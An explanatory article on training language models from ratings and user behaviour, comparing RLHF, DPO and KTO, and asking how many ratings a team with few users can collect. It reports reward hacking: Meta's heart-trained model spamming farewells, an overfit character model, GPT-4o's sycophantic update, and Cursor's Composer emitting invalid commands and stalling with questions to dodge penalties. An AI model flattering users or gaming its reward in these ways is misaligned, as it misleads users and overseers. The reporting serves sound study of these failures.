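# Training feedback for language models with few users

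## How ratings of answers train a language model

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer the person typing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert also known as the RLHF Book, shows the effect of this further training by comparing how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has only learned to continue text, outputs George W. Bush's name and then runs on through the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the further training, outputs Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

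Part of that further training uses judgments of the model's own answers. A person marks an answer good or bad, or picks the better of two, and the developers adjust the model towards answers that would be rated well. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is now one of several training stages. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics, developers also train on the result of the check. RLHF mostly shapes tone, format and other qualities that are hard to write down as a rule.

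Widely used products collect ratings from their users, with thumbs-up buttons or by showing two answers and asking which is better. A model with few users doesn't get enough ratings for them to be useful. This is often true of research models, small companies' models and national-language models, and it is true of every model before release.

Developers with few users can still use RLHF, because the method needs judgments and the training calculation is the same whoever supplies them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, on the rankings of about 40 hired contractors. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 papers that used feedback to steer large language models, and almost all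 relied on crowdworkers for training, evaluation or both. According to Lambert, professional workforces still generate the preference data for the most popular models. Developers depend on users because hired judges are expensive, can rate only so many answers, and have to guess what somebody else wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their own labellers hadn't written the prompts and could misread the intention behind them.

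### One prompt, two answers

Suppose someone writes, "My landlord is keeping my deposit. What can I do?" That message, together with any conversation before it, is the prompt. The model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to probabilities it computes, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different answers. Say answer A asks where the tenant lives and lists the papers to collect before writing to the landlord, while answer B just recommends a lawyer. A judge reads both and picks A. The developers store the prompt, the two answers and the choice as a record called a preference pair.

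Comparing answers in pairs is popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. But the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one, so both can be wrong. Lambert notes that a model can still learn from such a pair if the judge labelled it well. Judges also disagree with each other, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time.

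To learn from thousands of noisy choices, developers need a rule that connects how good an answer is with how often people choose it. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each answer gets a score $r$, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1. Since $\exp(-1)$ is about 0.37, the formula gives 1/1.37, or 0.73, so the judge should pick A in about 73 cases out of 100. A gap of zero gives 50, and a gap of 3 gives 95. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, because the formula uses only the gap. You therefore can't judge whether an answer is good from its score alone, and comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt can't determine how the scores for one prompt compare with the scores for another.

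### From the judgment to a changed model

Classic RLHF trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Developers take a copy of the language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the preference pairs. Suppose the untrained copy scores the landlord answers the wrong way round, with A at 0.5 and B at 0.8. Bradley-Terry then gives the judge's choice, A, a probability of only 0.43. Training adjusts the copy's weights to raise that probability, with larger adjustments when the probability is lower. After enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that nobody has read.

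The chat model then answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. No person takes part in this stage, and Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 user prompts without human labels. The reward model only approximates the judges, and it is accurate only for answers fairly like those it has seen. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\beta \log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$, where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current and the starting model give to answer $y$ on prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength. If training has made an answer 20 times likelier and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.3, so a score of 1 counts as 0.7. Even with such a penalty, high scores can be misleading. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025),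 in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chat model partly to attract heart reactions from users, and when they weighted that goal too heavily, the model began to sign off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs but drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that, for any scoring rule $r$, the model that best balances score against drift gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Rearranging this shows that the score equals $\beta \log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is impractical to compute, but it is the same for A and B, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference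 between their scores. This gives a formula for the judge's choice in terms of the chat model's own probabilities, and developers can train the chat model on it directly. Each step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger adjustment where the model currently has the order wrong. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for the reinforcement learning method PPO. The largest models in those experiments had 6 billion parameters, which is small now. DPO saves computing and engineering, but its drawback for a team with few judgments is that it learns only from prompts that have a judged pair, while a reward model can go on to score answers to any number of unjudged prompts.

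Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also works without pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it for answers marked individually as good or bad, which is the data a thumbs button produces. The score is again a log ratio, $r = \log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$. KTO compares it with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall, instead of with a rival answer's score. Training maximises $\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$ for a good answer and $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))$ for a bad one, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+\exp(-z))$ is the same S-shaped curve as in Bradley-Terry. If the model raises the probability of good answers in a crude way that makes it drift everywhere, $z_0$ rises too and cancels the gain. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for imbalanced data. With ten bad marks for every good one, the recommended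 setting counts each good mark 10 to 15 times as much as each bad one.

The results for KTO are encouraging for anyone with few ratings and an uneven mix of good and bad. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good examples and still did better than DPO on the full set. With Mistral-7B, they kept one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%, and won 63% of comparisons with reference answers, against DPO's 60%. The error margins on those two figures overlap, so it is safer to conclude only that KTO did no worse than DPO. A bigger reservation is that the researchers made their ratings by splitting existing preference pairs and labelling every winner good and every loser bad, a step they call naive. Ratings that users leave when they feel like it are a different kind of data. The researchers recommend KTO when feedback arrives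 as single ratings, especially if good and bad are unbalanced, and expect DPO to do better on pairs with little noise or contradiction. KTO gives little weight to examples that look very hard to fit, which protects it from mislabelled answers but can also keep the model from learning from difficult examples.

### Explicit and implicit, on-policy and off-policy

A thumbs-up or a choice between two answers is explicit feedback because the user intends it as a rating. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which someone later infers a judgment. Han and colleagues list several possible signals, including whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message and whether the user comes back the next day. They also class the heart reaction as implicit, but a user has to press and hold on a message to leave one, which makes it a deliberate rating. Implicit signals are attractive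 where ratings are few, since every conversation contains some behaviour and asking for ratings can be disruptive. But they are harder to interpret, since a user who leaves after one answer may be satisfied or fed up. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to train on what users' follow-up messages revealed, and found gains on short test questions but none on longer, more complex ones.

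The other distinction concerns who wrote the answers. In reinforcement learning, on-policy data comes from the version of the model that the next update will change. Lambert explains that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for answers from the same family of models. Judgments of some other model's answers are off-policy. Models differ in their phrasing, length and errors, so a judgment of a mistake that this model never makes corrects little. But off-policy data is available for anyone to download. Rafailov and colleagues used a set from the AI company Anthropic with 170,000 dialogues, whose final answers came from a large model that they couldn't identify. Before running DPO, they trained their own model to imitate the preferred answers, which brought it closer to the text that the judges had seen.

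### The two halves of coverage

Ratings help to the extent that the rated prompts and answers resemble the prompts the model will receive and the answers it will produce after training. This match is called coverage. A model without users has two separate gaps in coverage, because it lacks both prompts that people really send and ratings of its own answers.

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers, and all of its rankings came from contractors. Its experiments also give some idea of how much the choice of prompts matters. Ouyang and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two public collections of language tasks, using roughly a million examples from each. They compared both with a version of GPT-3 trained on about 13,000 prompts from customers and labellers, with example answers written by the labellers. On customers' prompts, the FLAN model's answers won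 29.8% of the comparisons and the T0 model's won 26.8%. The public collections lean towards tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The example answers also differed, so this isn't a clean test of the prompts, but the answers are unlikely to explain such a wide gap on their own, especially since the FLAN and T0 models had far more examples.

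The prompts that real users send also depend on what the current model can do. Customers rarely sent plain GPT-3 the direct instructions that InstructGPT was meant to follow, so OpenAI had its labellers write the first batch of prompts, partly based on uses described in waiting-list applications. A new model with a handful of testers probably faces the same problem, because people stop asking for things it can't do.

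A team can have real users' questions without on-policy judgments, meaning judgments of its own model's replies, and vice versa. It can take questions from another service's conversations and still not know how people would judge what its own model writes. Or it can pay annotators to compare replies that its model wrote to invented questions, which gives it on-policy judgments of conversations that nobody would have.

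Models with few users may lack users' prompts, ratings of their answers, or both, depending on the kind of model. A research model may collect a little of each through a public demonstration page, like the one from the Allen Institute for AI with its thumbs up and down. A small company's customers send real questions, but few of them and often on a narrow range of subjects. A national-language model has the further difficulty that much of the material it could borrow is in English. InstructGPT's training set, for example, was over 96% English. Unreleased models vary the most. A new laboratory's first model starts with neither prompts nor ratings, while a company with a popular product already has its users' prompts and their ratings of the previous version, which are close to on-policy in the looser sense. Such a company can also try out unreleased models on the public. Lambert reproduces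 a screen on which ChatGPT offered him answers from two different beta models.

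## What a large user base supplies

ChatGPT passed a million users soon after its launch in 2022. Interconnects' *Closed-API vs Open-source continues*, a newsletter post from shortly afterwards, predicted that OpenAI would gain a huge data advantage and that open-source developers would struggle to close the gap. It described a process in which users supplied prompts and hired contractors supplied answers. Meta, OpenAI and the coding company Cursor have since published fuller accounts of what they collect from their users. Ratings are only part of this feedback, and in some ways the most troublesome part.

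### From logged conversations to a new model

The developers of a popular product can repeatedly release a model, record how people use it, train a successor on those records, and test the successor on some of the same people. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such cycle in unusual detail. The team, at Meta, built 15 generations of a model for a service where people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

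The service produces millions of conversations, far more than the team can train on. Filters first remove those that raise privacy or safety concerns. A small language model then converts each remaining text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, so the team can drop prompts that nearly repeat each other. The team then adjusts the mix so that at least 10% of the sample comes from the first exchange of a conversation and no character accounts for more than 3%. It also balances languages, purposes and conversation lengths.

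Paid annotators and users both supply judgments of the sampled replies. The annotators read the conversations and rank alternative replies, and the team trains Bradley-Terry reward models on the rankings. Users supply judgments through their behaviour. Nie and colleagues tried five signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. For most of these, they trained a separate model to predict whether a reply would trigger the behaviour.

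Behaviour of this kind is hard to learn from, because most replies get no reaction, and a missing reaction doesn't show whether the user liked the reply. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses copying as its example. A user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to copy. Suppose users like 60% of answers to factual questions and copy half of the ones they like, while in casual chat they like 80% and copy 5% of those. The copying rates are then 30% and 4%. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as bad will score casual replies far lower, even though users liked more of them.

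Wang and colleagues propose estimating the two probabilities separately, and they prove that this removes the bias if the estimates are right. But the logs contain only enough information to estimate the product of the two. If users copy 30% of responses, they might like 60% and copy half of those, or like half and copy 60% of those, so separating the probabilities requires extra assumptions. They tested the method on simulated reactions generated from datasets with known ratings, so it is still unclear how well it works on real traffic.

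A product's logs also rarely contain two answers to the same prompt. To measure how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of preference pairs and discarded one answer from each. A reward model trained on the remaining single ratings was 3% less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on the full pairs. The gap narrowed as the data grew and became marginal beyond 100,000 examples, so the lack of pairs would hurt a team with few ratings more than it hurts Meta.

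With reward models in place, the CharacterFlywheel team builds the next chat model. For each sampled prompt, the team picks a suitable model from several candidates, generates a number of replies, and keeps the highest-scoring reply if it passes a threshold. This method is called rejection sampling. The team first trains the new model to imitate the kept replies, then runs a short round of DPO to make urgent fixes to safety and style, and finally applies reinforcement learning.

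Choosing prompts for that last stage is tricky because reward scores for different prompts aren't comparable. The team first tried to find hard prompts by their low average scores, and ended up with four times too many role-playing and romantic conversations, because long conversations get lower scores whatever their quality. The team now looks for prompts where the scores of several replies vary widely.

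### Testing on live traffic

The cycle ends with a live comparison, usually called an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to the old model or the new one and compares what they do. Because the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, a large enough difference in behaviour can be attributed to the model. Meta's character service typically gives each group 10% of its traffic for a week.

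Nie and colleagues compare two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Depth alone can mislead, because a model that drives casual users away could raise the average among those who stay, so there is good reason to report both.

Other companies run such tests routinely. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the feature of its Copilot assistant that suggests a programmer's next edit. It tests each candidate offline, then has its staff use it, then runs an A/B test.

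### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues used live traffic both as training data and as the final test. Their system, Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback (RLUF), predicts which messages from Meta's AI assistant will receive a heart, or "Love" reaction, which only about 0.1% of messages get. The team preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts were most strongly linked to users returning. When the share of hearts on a new user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. This is a correlation, and people who already like the product may both leave hearts and return.

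The training set had a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the model's message and a label for whether that message received a heart. The team raised the share of messages with hearts to 10%, or 100,000 examples. At the natural rate, collecting that many different messages with hearts takes about 100 million messages. The finished reward model scored a message with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

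The predictor did even better at comparing whole models. The team had ten earlier versions of the assistant, and knew from A/B tests how each had changed the rate at which users gave hearts. They ran each version on the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the predicted scores. Those averages had a 0.95 correlation with the actual changes. Meta can therefore use the predictor to reject a bad candidate before any user sees it. But none of those versions was trained to get hearts. Training a model against the predictor is a harder test of it, because the model may learn to give answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

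For that test, Han and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3 70B. They weighted a helpfulness score learned from annotators at 0.7 and a safety score at 0.3 in all three, and varied only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers on safety test | Messages containing "bye" |
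|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

With a million prompts and a base rate of 0.1%, the 9.7% gain means roughly 1,097 hearts instead of 1,000. Han and colleagues calculate a 3.4% chance that luck alone would produce a gap at least that large. Their calculation treats each prompt as an independent trial, but they assigned whole users to each version, and one user may write many prompts. The true uncertainty about the 9.7% gain is therefore probably larger. The 28% gain is large enough that luck would still be an unlikely explanation after correcting for this.

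Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the middle version and 16% for the strongest. These percentages are hard to interpret because only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. The strongest version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 times in 100. They would prefer the baseline's answer to the middle version's about 52 times in 100. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that RLUF raised the heart rate while maintaining helpfulness and safety. This is roughly fair for the middle version's helpfulness, but both versions gave more unsafe answers than the baseline.

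The "Sending Love" farewells arose because people tend to leave a heart when a conversation is ending. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The strongest version said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users seldom leave a heart on a refusal, even a justified one, so the reward model gave good refusals lower scores. The team tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but this helped little, so they relied on the safety score to compensate.

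Hearts also came from a narrow range of uses, concentrated in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The gains in the live test were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Even 100 million messages may therefore provide little evidence about what makes a good answer to a tax question.

### Fifteen generations of a character model

The character service relied on annotators throughout. Nie and colleagues used the annotators' rankings as the main source of reward because the team could control the quality and mix of that data, while user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

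Before the public launch in July 2024, the team built seven of the fifteen generations with internal testers, paid annotators and a few small live trials. Human judges preferred version 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 37.4% of comparisons and version 7 in 46.2%. The share of replies that a language model judged to break the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 7.5% in version 7. These gains are encouraging for teams with few users, although Meta could pay for far more annotation than most of them.

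The eight later versions went to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. Seven of them raised engagement in week-long A/B tests, by as much as 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception, version 12, left breadth flat and lowered depth by 2.9%. Before its release, a reward model trained on user traffic had scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had learned to score well on the first reward model instead of pleasing people. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide disagreement between the two reward models, as a warning. They needed a live test to discover the problem, but a team without one could still check for disagreement, which only requires two reward models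 trained on different data.

By then the team had also tried training reward models directly on user reactions, but found four biases that made the models unsuitable for reinforcement learning.

When a model asks a clarifying question, users often wait until the final answer to give a thumbs-up. A reward model trained on these ratings therefore scores long answers higher than useful questions.

Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. This tendency favours flattery and also produced the farewells in RLUF.

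The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down differs widely between uses of the product, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict the rating by recognising the kind of conversation, without assessing the reply. At best, such a score can't distinguish between two replies to the same prompt, and at worst it could favour replies that steer the conversation towards subjects where users give more thumbs up.

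Finally, the reward models gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. A user who was already happy is likely to rate the next reply highly, whatever it contains.

### Why the two Meta teams disagree

Han and colleagues conclude that developers can train directly on user reactions if they balance this against other goals, but Nie and colleagues advise against it, at least in reinforcement learning. Both teams worked at Meta and started from Llama models, so the disagreement needs explaining.

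Part of the difference comes from how each team measured success. RLUF trained its model to earn heart reactions from users and used the same reactions to evaluate it. The character service measured whether people kept coming back and how much they used it. A model that ends conversations warmly can earn more hearts but do badly on return visits and use. Han and colleagues, who developed RLUF, suspect that such behaviour wins short-term approval but reduces long-term engagement.

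The methods are also more similar than their conclusions suggest. RLUF generated four answers to each prompt and trained on the best-scoring one. Similarly, Nie and colleagues use predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation as extra scores when they choose which replies the next model should imitate. They rule out using those predictions as the target of reinforcement learning, where the model keeps adapting to the reward model's errors. They cite the failure of version 12 as one reason, but their explanation of it concerns overfitting in general and doesn't isolate the effect of user signals.

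The evidence in both papers seems to favor the more cautious verdict. Han and colleagues saw no obvious gaming of the reward in their middle version, yet its rate of "bye" had nearly tripled and its follow-up questions had halved. Nie and colleagues warn about these distortions, which appeared at a weight of only 0.1. Han and colleagues sensibly suggest fixing this in future work by counting the heart score only for answers that also score highly on the helpfulness model.

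### Thumbs ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI had a similar failure with a much larger audience. On Friday 25 April it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

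OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail. The company trains its models on a combination of reward signals, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and in its early assessment OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings were therefore probably only part of the cause.

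Before the launch, OpenAI's usual offline tests and a small A/B test looked good, but some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. No formal test measured flattery, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable test results. It relied on the test results and launched the model, which it now calls the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check here because OpenAI's live tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained partly on thumbs ratings will flatter more, and a test that counts those ratings will show an improvement. A live test can catch a mistake in the training signal only if it measures something other than that signal. The experts who talked to the model at length did notice a problem, and a team of any size can run the same kind of check.

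### Learning from live use in a code editor

Chat users have to take an extra step to leave a rating, but in some other products ordinary use produces a judgment every time. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Every suggestion it shows ends in an acceptance or a rejection, whereas users gave a heart to only one in a thousand messages from Meta's assistant.

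Cursor wanted fewer distracting suggestions, so the model had to learn when to show nothing. Jain explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximises reward makes no suggestion below that point. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

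To improve the model, Cursor uses a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\, R(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is what the model does, $R$ is the reward, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $J$ is the average reward. The formula gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the average reward. It does this by averaging over many suggestions the changes that would make each rewarded suggestion more likely and each penalised one less likely. The average is correct only if the suggestions came from the current model, so each update makes the old data out of date. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

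The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed for the same amount of use. Nearly all of the benefit came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interaction into rewards, updates the model, checks it offline and releases it. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are modest gains for so much data. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy even with fresh data,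 and they need large batches to make progress.

Training on live use also exposed flaws in Composer's reward. Composer works by issuing commands to other programs, and Cursor at first discarded every example that contained an invalid command. Composer then began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs data had pushed in the opposite direction, towards too few questions, and neither signal measured whether the user needed to be asked.

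### What is hard to buy, and what users can't provide

A stream of current prompts is valuable even when someone other than the users judges the replies. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and one on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the copy trained on newer prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth. The older prompts included replies from earlier versions that the current model would no longer write.

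Reward models go out of date for similar reasons. The team trained one on annotated conversations up to September 2024. It agreed with annotators on 72.5% of the September comparisons but only 57.2% of October's, where guessing would give 50%. After retraining with the October data, it reached 72.1%. A company with heavy traffic can keep giving its annotators new conversations, and it will also see failures that its own staff might never trigger. In Meta's logs, some people wrote in Hindi and got replies in English. The team cut the rate of this failure from 75% to 1.5% on a hard test set built to measure it.

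Users also have something at stake. A programmer who keeps a bad edit has to live with the result, while an annotator who picks the worse answer usually doesn't. Cursor can build a close copy of a programmer's computer for training, but Jackson and colleagues find the programmer much harder to simulate. Users also know what they meant. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared revised answers written with and without the user's feedback. Revisions that used the feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, yet language models acting as judges frequently preferred the ones that hadn't fixed it. Such weak judging may explain some of the mixed results Liu and colleagues got from follow-up messages.

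Live tests are probably the hardest of these things to replace. Before its character service launched, Meta tried versions 2, 3 and 4 on small groups of users. The estimated effects were positive, but some were too uncertain to rule out no effect because too few people had taken part. Most less-used models always have too few users to get clearer results.

Users are much less useful for judging whether an answer is true. People who ask a question often can't check the reply, so a confident mistake can get the same thumbs-up as a correct answer. Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, even though people leave hearts on answers they believe to be correct. They expected it to help only with tone and style. Annotators who judge how engaging a reply is don't protect accuracy either. Version 7 of the character model, which Meta built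 before the public launch, scored 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the Llama model it started from scored 68.0%. Han and colleagues advise using predicted hearts to approve a new model only alongside separate checks of its factual accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

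## How many conversations a usable set of ratings takes

Suppose a university runs a public demonstration page where its model answers 10,000 messages a day. If visitors left hearts on about one message in a thousand, as Meta's users do, the university would collect ten a day. It would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to match the 100,000 in Meta's training set.

A team can use a smaller set of ratings. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs, including about 50,000 from two public sets with human ratings. If the university sometimes shows two answers side by side, and 1% of messages lead to a choice between them, collecting 82,000 choices would take 8.2 million messages, or two and a quarter years. By then the university will probably have replaced its model, so many of the choices will be out of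 date.

Rare subjects are harder still. Suppose a subject makes up a share $q$ of messages and users rate a share $r$ of answers. To collect $k$ ratings on that subject, a service needs on average

$$\frac{k}{q\,r}$$

messages. If one message in a thousand is about a dispute with a landlord and users rate 1% of answers, 100 ratings take 100/(0.001 × 0.01), or 10 million messages. The university would wait 1,000 days for them. Even this is probably optimistic, because the formula assumes that people rate legal answers as often as any others, whereas Meta's hearts clustered in a few kinds of conversation.

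### Comparing two versions

A small service needs fewer ratings if it only wants to know which of two versions people prefer. When the true win rate is near one half, a single vote has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average of $n$ independent votes has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about $0.98/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 votes the margin is 10 percentage points either way, with 400 it is 5, and with 1,600 it is 2.5. If 1% of the university's messages lead to a vote, collecting 400 votes takes four days.

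Finding a real difference reliably takes more votes than the margin suggests. If the new version would win 55% of the time in the long run, 400 votes will put the result clearly above 50% only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes nearly 800 votes. Arena, a public website where visitors choose between the answers of anonymous models, has a similar minimum. It waits for at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it lists a model, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

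Very close contests can remain unsettled even with far more data. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of a dataset from Chatbot Arena (Arena's earlier name), changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, a user had preferred a much smaller model to the version that took first place.

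Comparisons based on hearts or thumbs are much slower, because most messages get neither. The usual guide to the size of an A/B test is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

observations for each version, which Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) describe as a widely adopted rule of thumb in academia and industry. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one observation and $\delta$ is the smallest difference that the test should detect.

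The 16 comes from testing at the 5% significance level and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$. With $n$ observations per version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A measured difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the measured difference to exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in total. Setting $\delta = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives $15.7\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$, and rounding up the coefficient gives 16.

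When users either leave a reaction or don't, $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the reaction rate. Suppose the rate is 0.1% and the team wants to detect a 10% relative change, from 0.1% to 0.11%. The rule gives 16 × 0.001 × 0.999/0.0001², or about 1.6 million messages per version. The university would have to use all its traffic for the test for 320 days. The next table applies the same formula to other rates and changes.

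| Reaction rate | Messages per version to detect a 5% relative change | 10% change | 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.4 million | 1.6 million | 178,000 |
| 1% | 634,000 | 158,000 | 17,600 |
| 10% | 57,600 | 14,400 | 1,600 |

Measuring something that happens in 10% of messages instead of 0.1% cuts the number of conversations needed more than a hundredfold. A small service therefore has good reason to measure common behaviour, such as users rephrasing a question, even though it is harder to interpret than a heart.

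The rule also shows that Meta's live test established little about the milder of its two models trained on heart reactions. With about a million prompts per version, the test had only a 56% chance of detecting a true gain of 9.7%. Han and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval for the gain of less than 1% to nearly 19%.

A team running a slow test is also tempted to keep checking the results and stop as soon as they look good. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* warns against this and recommends choosing the sample size in advance. The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single look at the data, and each further look raises the chance that a random difference will appear "significant". A team that can't wait 320 days should test for a larger change from the start.

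### How far a reward model can go on few judgments

An estimate of how long ratings take to collect is only useful if you know how many a reward model needs. Researchers have mostly studied this with simulated judges, because collecting enough human judgments would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth, had it label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of those labels.

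Gao and colleagues found that small reward models did hardly better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger models needed nearly as many comparisons to pass this threshold, though the researchers say some of their other internal results contradict this. Above the threshold, every model improved with more data. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the final scores, but using four times as many distinct comparisons improved them substantially.

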